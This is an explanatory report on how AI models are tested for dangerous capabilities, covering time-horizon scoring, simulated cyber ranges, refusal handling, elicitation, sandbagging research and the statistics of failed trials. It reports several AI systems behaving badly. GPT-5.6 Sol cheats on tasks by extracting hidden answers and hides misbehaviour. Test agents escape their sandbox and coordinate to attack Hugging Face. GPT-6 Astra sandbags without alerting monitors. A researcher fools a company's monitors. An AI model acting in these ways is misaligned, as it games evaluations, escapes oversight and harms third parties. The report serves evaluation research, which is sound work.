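METR got three very different horizons from the same data when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

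| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The second interval extends to nearly six years of full-time work, so the data provided almost no upper limit. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

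A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester leaves out the five cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. In METR's data, leaving out the cheating attempts removed every attempt at several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

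No way of scoring cheating is right for every purpose. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. This may be reasonable for AI research, because a program that only passes its tests by cheating does not advance the field. For rogue replication, it could underestimate the danger, since a model trying to stay online would benefit from finding weaknesses that nobody had planned for. Cheating had been a much smaller problem seven months earlier, when METR found 14 clear cases in 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes raised the model's time horizon by only about an hour.

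METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond other leading models. The trend makes the higher figures look unlikely, because the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to rise from 2 hours 42 minutes to 71 hours in seven months, and every month to reach 270 hours. But METR had warned in November that the trend might break, and it was now using the trend to decide which measurement to believe. The verdict did have some margin for error, because even a model with a 71-hour horizon is far from able to replace a research department.

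METR also found the model's bad behaviour partly reassuring. The model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents that the company then shared. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that testers cannot determine whether they had through a traditional pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the company's systems.

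METR's experience at Anthropic gives this reassurance only limited support. A METR researcher, acting as a model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning, so METR thought that current models would find this very hard to do.

### Simulated company networks

For cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI notes that its ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and that they have not had active defenders, as a well-protected company would.

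One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Security professionals need about 20 hours for it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had solved it when AISI first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges soon afterwards.

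| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
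| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview thus succeeded more than half the time at a task that takes people about 20 hours, the length METR had used as its upper bound for OpenAI. A result on one network can't establish a time horizon, but it shows how far a model's ability at a particular task can differ from a general figure for software tasks. AISI also noted that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt, so an attacker who paid for more might have succeeded more often.

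Zero Energy, which AISI had expected to remain unsolved through 2026, was much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. They received no instructions beyond this goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

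The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence of ability, because a streak that long would happen less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below 78%.

The network was easier to break into than AISI had intended. An error in the router's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Individual computers had automatic protection, but no security team was there to notice the attack and respond. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and unlike most company networks, this one had no cloud services or real users.

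These shortcomings weaken the evidence that the Astra models could break into a real company with good security, because a security team might have stopped them. But they make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative, because if it failed with the same advantages, it would probably also have failed against a better-defended version of the network. Mathur reports that AISI plans to separate the two parts of the attack in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

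AISI believes the models can probably do more than it saw, according to Engadget. Help Net Security reports that a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guide could improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

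Irregular, another outside tester, found clearer limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Although GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, it still failed at some attacks. Those failures do not support the claim that it is too weak to cause serious damage.

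OpenAI no longer makes that claim. It had already placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical threshold in September, and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI considers its results to support that rating for both Astra models. The safety of the public versions now depends on safeguards, which AISI had switched off for its tests. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI found that Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI noticed and blocked them first.

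### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents caused direct harm while OpenAI was testing them. During a cybersecurity evaluation, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes how the agents found new vulnerabilities, escaped their test environment and got into the company's live network. No user had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

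In an investigation published in August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. METR had seen similar cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier, but this time trying to do well on a test led the agents to attack a real company.

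The intrusion was far from catastrophic, but it partly answers the objection that simulated networks are unrealistically easy, because Hugging Face was a real company with a live network. It also shows that a developer needs some idea of what a model can do before setting up the tests, so that the test environment is secure enough to contain the model.

The timing also weakens METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Even a company that is good at finding misbehaviour in its records may find it too late to stop an attack.

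A time horizon would also have given little warning of how the agents would work together. METR measures it by having an agent attempt each task in a separate run. Hundreds of agents that share what they learn can divide up an attack and try many approaches at once, so a group could carry out an attack even if each agent seemed too weak for it when tested alone.

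## Making sure the model shows its full ability

Testing agents one at a time is only one way to underestimate them. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, gets poor instructions or tools, runs out of time or attempts, was not trained for the task, or fails on purpose. Elicitation means removing these causes. They all make a model look weaker than it is, so repeating the test does not average them out. Ten runs with the same poor setup give ten similar low scores, which can look like a precise measurement.

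A low test score supports the inability argument only to the extent that the testers tried hard to raise it. If a model passes a test with modest effort, the developer already knows it cannot use that argument, because more elicitation would only raise the score.

### Refusals

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI added no training data and did no further fine-tuning, and changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. Any large difference between the two models' scores on a knowledge test should therefore come from refusals.

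OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific developed one such test, which covers knowledge of biological risks. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score if refusals count as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score if refusals count as correct | Not reported | 85.0% |

A tester who had only GPT-6 Astra and accepted its raw score would have placed the model almost 17 points below the line. The same weights score 5 points above the line when the model refuses less often and its remaining refusals count as correct. OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 at High, and with this adjustment the model scored above the line on three of four biology tests. The choice of scoring rule could have decided the result for a developer trying to show that a model was below High.

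Testers can score refusals in three ways. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, refuses 20 and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong, 75% if the tester leaves them out and 80% if they count as correct. Counting them as correct is the most cautious rule, because it assumes the model could have answered every refused question correctly. Leaving them out assumes the refused questions were about as hard as the rest.

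Comparing the two OpenAI models gives a rough check of that last assumption. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 19.8 points fewer questions than GPT-6 Astra and scored 15 points higher. If the whole gain came from questions that GPT-6 Astra had refused, GPT-Rosalind-6 got about 76% of those extra questions right (15 / 19.8), while GPT-6 Astra got 89% of the questions it answered right (63.3 / 70.8). The refused questions therefore seem to have been harder, and leaving them out would have somewhat overstated what GPT-6 Astra knew. The calculation is approximate because OpenAI scored the most common answer from 32 attempts, and a model may refuse a question in some attempts and answer it in others.

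Testing a version that doesn't refuse is better than adjusting the score afterwards. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, reported preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It compared variants with different safeguards, all from one *checkpoint* (a saved state of the model's weights), and found extreme differences on its test of whether a model would help someone get past the screening of DNA orders.

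| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All safeguards of the public version | 100% |
| Biology filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology filters off, updated version | 100% |
| No biology safeguards | 0% |

SecureBio could have learned nothing about the model's ability at this task from the public version alone. The model's score of 69.8% came from the variant without safeguards. On the virology questions, however, all four variants scored between about 59% and 62% once SecureBio excluded refusals. This agreement suggests that excluding refusals corrected for the effect of the safeguards on those questions, because safeguards should not change what the model knows.

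Some refusals are hard to recognise. In some cases, the first variant without filters replaced a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. A grader who looked only for dangerous output might record a failure, but SecureBio warns that the same help could work for a dangerous sequence.

Refusals can also change after a test. SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A tester who corrects a score for refusals should count them in the same run, because a refusal rate from a month earlier may no longer apply.

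### Instructions, tools and budget

Small differences in setup can also change a score. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's result on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that the model had been able to search the web, while the models it was compared with had not. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher figure is more relevant to an inability argument because a real attacker can search the web too.

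Testers can't tell in advance which tools will help. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training an OpenAI model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, most of the improvement came from stopping the model from refusing requests and from letting it browse the web. In hacking exercises, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The researchers also had to block websites that published solutions, because looking up an answer is not evidence that a model can break into a system whose weaknesses nobody has described.

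Developers can advise outside testers on how to get a model's best performance, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, which kept control of its own methods. Testers can follow such advice with little effort and easily check whether it helps by running the test with and without it. But a developer that wants a low score has no incentive to offer its best techniques, so METR asked OpenAI for an assurance on this point.

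Testers can also give hints. Every model that Wallace and colleagues tested in simulated networks scored 0% without them. A model that succeeds with a hint may lack only one step, which an attacker with some skill could supply.

A test's budget covers how long the model may reason, how many actions it may take and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a task in each independent attempt. A tester who runs 10 attempts then has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 100 has an 87% chance of at least one success.

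Whether an attacker can make so many attempts depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. They consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker who searches public source code for weaknesses on a private computer. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

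A tester can check whether the budget was large enough by plotting the score against the budget. Wallace and colleagues ran many copies of the model on biology questions and took the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the score, so a larger budget of that kind would not have helped. But on AISI's simulated networks, performance was still rising when the tokens ran out, so those results are only a lower bound on the models' ability.

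### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Even a model with good tools and no filters may do better after further training. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Gpt-oss is a pair of *open-weight* models, meaning that anyone can download their weights.

This test matters most for models whose weights will be released. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, an attacker has to get past its refusals and filters, and the developer can refuse to train it on dangerous material. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model in private. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. An attacker can train the model to stop refusing. When OpenAI's researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, its refusal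 rate fell to nearly zero, and it still answered difficult science questions as well as before.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing power, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than what most attackers have. They trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They saved the professional-level hacking exercises for the final test.

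The biology version improved substantially. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built a dataset to teach it that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three.

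The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on the professional exercises was within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3 on every cybersecurity test. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, which Clymer and colleagues considered the best elicitation method in 2024. They also let the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent.

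According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a senior review group at the company concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after this training. This result contributed to the decision to publish the weights. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

The evidence is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. In cybersecurity, the model remained weak after several kinds of training and prompting, so its low score probably reflected a real lack of ability. In biology, the judgment relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. If that placement was too lenient, OpenAI made the same mistake with gpt-oss. In SecureBio's own biology tests, the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average. By then, OpenAI was treating another of its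 models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

An attacker might also get more out of the model than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and contained no examples of previously unknown weaknesses in real software. They used simple tools and did not put back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Because OpenAI cannot recall the weights, an open-weight release needs a larger safety margin than a release through the developer's servers. That margin also has to cover methods that do not exist yet.

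The test is also useful for models that stay on a developer's servers, because someone could steal the weights and some developers let customers fine-tune their models.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could keep its score low whatever tools and budget it had. To find out whether testers would notice, researchers have built models that hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew what each model could do with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability other methods recovered without it.

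Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully recovered the ability. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a serious limit for the most capable models, because nobody can demonstrate a task that a model does better than any person.

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when told to, could do worse on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on general ones. Good results in mathematics or programming therefore don't rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming on questions about weapons.

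In both studies, the researchers told or trained the models to underperform. A model that started underperforming on its own might hide its ability better or worse. The experiments show that the behaviour is possible and that training can often undo it, but they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs.

Detecting sandbagging has proved harder than undoing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team try to identify which ones did. The second team could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

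A tester who wants to know only whether a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe does not need to know whether a low score comes from sandbagging or lack of practice. If the score jumps after a little training, the tester should use the higher score. If it stays low after good training, both explanations become less likely. Such training could also help explain the uneven biology results of GPT-6.2, a model Mowshowitz suspected of underperforming.

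Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By September 2026, this evidence had become weaker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and can solve many more tasks without writing any. When OpenAI told it to underperform, it seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI did not report that the model sandbags without being told to. But if monitors can miss sandbagging that testers requested, the lack of an alert is weak evidence that a low score reflects the model's full ability.

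### When the model knows that it is being tested

OpenAI also measured how often GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that it might be in a test. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had the model continue them with simulated tools. Such statements appeared in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, real work was 0.76%.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of voiced test awareness in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could. All these figures count only what the models wrote down, so the true rates may be higher.

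Evaluation awareness weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching may behave differently after release. Apollo, which had only three days with the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In a test of ability, awareness makes the score misleading only if the model also has a reason to fail and acts on it.

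Testers can compare a model's results in cases where it voiced suspicion that it was being tested with its results in other cases. OpenAI did this for misbehaviour in the coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra had about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI kept only the cases in which neither model had voiced suspicion. The improvement therefore did not depend on the suspicions that the models wrote down, though OpenAI could not exclude cases where a model was suspicious but did not write it down. Testers could make the same comparison for ability. A much lower score in the cases with voiced suspicion would be a reason to distrust the result, although those cases might also be harder.

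### What to do with a week

Outside testers rarely have time to try every method. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with the developer's biology filters off, and considered its results on longer tasks less conclusive than those on its question sets. The safety margin has to allow for any ability that the untried methods might have revealed.

Suppose a model scores 55% on a test with a threshold of 80%, and refuses 15% of the questions. The table subtracts an allowance for each thing the tester had no time to do. The allowance for web search is the 2.4 points that GPT-6 Astra gained from it on one biology test, rounded up. The allowance for training is 4 points, because extra methods added no more than that in the gpt-oss hacking tests.

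| What the tester allows for | Possible score | Margin below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 25 points |
| Refusals, all counted as correct | 70% | 10 points |
| No web search | 73% | 7 points |
| No further training | 77% | 3 points |

The allowances come from other models and tests, so a margin of 3 points is too small to rely on. In biology, where gpt-oss gained much more from training, there might be no margin.

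The quickest improvement is to get a version of the model without safeguards, so that the tester can measure the effect of refusals instead of allowing 15 points for it. This takes the tester almost no time, but the developer has to agree to provide that version. If it scores 62%, the tester recovers 8 points of margin, and if it scores 70%, the full allowance was needed.

The tester has to choose between trying many tasks briefly and a few thoroughly. To argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, it makes sense to start with the tasks it came closest to completing, and to give it better tools and more attempts until its score stops rising. The other tasks then get little scrutiny, so the verdict has to be narrower.

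Fine-tuning takes the most time and expertise. A tester can reasonably skip it if the model is far below the line, will stay on the developer's servers and can be withdrawn. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or the model is within a few points of the line, the tester needs either to fine-tune the model or to set a much stricter pass mark. The tester can also decline to give a verdict. SecureBio's policy is to state in its public report when it lacked enough access to assess some aspect of a model.

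## How much a failed test proves when testing is narrow

After trying to bring out a model's full ability, testers often have only a count of its attempts at a dangerous task, all of them failures. Ten failures in a row don't prove that the model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds once in five attempts on average would fail ten in a row about 11% of the time.

### What a run of failures rules out

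Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding in every trial (one attempt at a task), and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a given value of *p* would make such a run less than 5% likely, the run rules out that value with 95% confidence. The highest value that remains possible is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails every trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26% after 10 trials, 3% after 100, and just under 1% after 299. For more than about 30 trials, 3 / *n* is a good approximation of this bound, where *n* is the number of trials.

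GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ten failures at long software projects therefore ruled out only success rates above 26% on such projects. GPT-4o's 100 failures at self-replication tasks ruled out rates above 3%, if the trials were independent. The true rates may have been much lower, or even zero. With 299 trials, a single success raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of failing to clear a model that is weak enough. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's success rate is below 1%, and the true rate is 0.1%. In 299 trials, the model has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, which would prevent the developer from clearing it. The test's power, its chance of clearing this model, is therefore 74%. Researchers often consider a power below 80% too low, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). Running 473 trials and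 allowing one success would raise the power to 92% while keeping 95% confidence.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) applies this kind of test to published evaluations. It reports that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous ability were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract does not name the evaluations or say how far short they fell, but the check is easy to make. A test with fewer than 299 trials cannot show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, because the upper bound on the rate is above 1% even if the model fails every trial. If OpenAI had wanted to show this for GPT-4o, it would have needed about three times the 100 trials it ran.

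Testers can decide the number of trials as they go, but they can't simply stop when the results look good. If they repeat a 299-trial test because the model succeeded, and report only a second run with no successes, their chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% success rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

A *sequential test* avoids this problem by keeping a running score of how many times more likely the results are if the model's success rate is 0.1% than if it is 1%. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by about 1.009 (0.999 / 0.99), and each success divides it by 10. The tester clears the model if the score reaches 20, which would happen at most 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%, however long the test went on. Reaching 20 takes 332 failures if there are no successes, and each success adds about 254 to the number of failures needed. The minimum of 332 trials is more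 than 299 but far fewer than the 473 in the fixed test with good power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that sequential testing can save up to 40% of the trials on average when the model lacks the ability.

### Testing several abilities

Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time at each of five dangerous tasks, and testers run 299 trials of each. Each task has about a 5% chance of producing no successes, so the chance that the model wrongly looks safe on at least one task is about 22%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% error among the five tests, leaving 1% for each. To rule out a 1% success rate, testers then need 459 failures in a row on each task, which raises the total from 1,495 trials to 2,295.

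A developer needs this correction if it acts on each result separately, for example by removing safeguards only for the abilities that appear to be absent. If it clears the model only when the model fails every trial in all five tests, 299 trials per test are enough. A model with a 1% success rate on even one of the abilities would then be cleared at most 5% of the time.

One trial can provide evidence about several abilities if they overlap enough. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that measuring a model's performance in 20 unrelated settings can take about 20 times as many trials as measuring it in one. If the settings overlap a great deal, the number of trials grows far more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of settings. A tester making a claim about 20 kinds of company network therefore has to know how similar the networks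 are.

Claims about every possible task are even harder to prove. Wu and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the model, testers who see only its answers cannot in general certify that it always follows a rule, because all its errors might be in cases they did not try. Arguments that a model is incapable of something have the same problem. A model might fail on nearly every network but still be able to break into a few, and an attacker may need only one.

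### Repeated runs and adaptive attacks

A report of 300 failures could mean that a model failed 300 different tasks once each, or 30 tasks ten times each. If the model lacks a skill that one task requires, it will fail that task every time, so the tenth run adds almost no information about other tasks. METR saw this pattern in GPT-5.

Survey statisticians correct for such repetition by calculating an effective number of trials, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of runs and *m* is the number of runs per task. *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table applies this formula to 30 tasks with ten runs each, in which every run failed.

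| Similarity of runs (*ρ*) | Effective trials | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correction is only approximate, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, but repetition always makes a clean result less informative. Kaur's example, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, concerns harmful answers rather than ability. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. This puts the share of problem prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But users receive answers, and nobody can calculate the share of harmful answers from the card because Anthropic counted flagged prompts instead.

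If a human expert tries 100 prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. One good campaign can still be stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose experts would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with a safe one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model (90% against 10%), so a reviewer who started with even odds should lower the probability that the model is dangerous to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, if a dangerous model gave a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 fixed prompts and a safe one to 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much.

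Testers need to measure the 90% figure, which they can do by running the same campaign on a model known to have the ability, such as the password-locked models from the elicitation experiments. Kaur says that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a failed campaign is strong evidence or none. The measured rate may be too high if the model under test recognises the test and hides its ability better than the reference model did.

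### From the test to the number of attackers

Attackers may make far more attempts than testers do. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts at misuse will produce 10 successes on average. The table shows how many successful attacks are still possible when the model failed every attempt in testing.

| Trials, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts, at the bound |
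|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A developer might want 95% confidence that the chance of attackers succeeding even once is below 5%. The developer would then need about 58 trials, all of which the model fails, for each attempt that attackers will make, or about 58,000 trials for 1,000 attempts. No developer could run that many trials of a task that takes a model hours, let alone one that takes people weeks in a laboratory.

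How likely a success is to lead to an attack depends on the task. If only 1 in 100 people who got past the tested step went on to complete an attack, 10 successes would lead to 0.1 attacks on average. But an attacker who finds a method that works can share it, and the others would then succeed far more often than 1% of the time.

How many trials are enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should approve the release only if the evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 100 towards safety. A clean test would need 914 trials to distinguish an unsafe harm rate of 1% from a safe rate of half that. It would need 9,203 trials for an unsafe rate of 0.1%, and 92,096 for 0.01%. Kaur reviewed eight public sets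 of safety questions. The largest had 2,100 prompts, which can provide useful evidence about common harms but is far too few for rare ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a dangerous answer, instead of recording only whether it did. If a model refuses a prompt 999 times out of 1,000, an ordinary test would probably record a refusal and miss the 0.1% chance of a dangerous answer. They then used the ten riskiest prompts in the test to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

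The prediction relies on a regular pattern: each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability of a dangerous answer shrinks by roughly the same factor. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Their negative natural logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. For 10,000 prompts the negative logarithm would be about 5.2, or a 0.6% chance, and for 100,000 it would be about 3.9, or 2%.

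Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also predicted how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions.

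Developers could use such forecasts to find weak points before release, but a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, and the researchers assumed that the test prompts resembled those people would send later. Their forecasts reached at most a thousand times the size of the test, while real models answer billions of requests. The chemistry experiments also measured whether a model would reveal what it knew. To apply the method to an inability argument, a developer would have to estimate tiny chances of success on long tasks, which would again take very many runs.

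### What more trials cannot repair

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the real danger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines models that behave differently under a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If the condition occurs in 1 in 10,000 test prompts, a tester who runs 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never meeting it. The test would usually find nothing dangerous, even if the model produced dangerous output every time the condition held. The paper proves that testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk from such models if they can expect to meet the condition at most a few times.

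Kaur looked for such a mismatch by comparing two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most users are not attackers, so this does not show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. To check that, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

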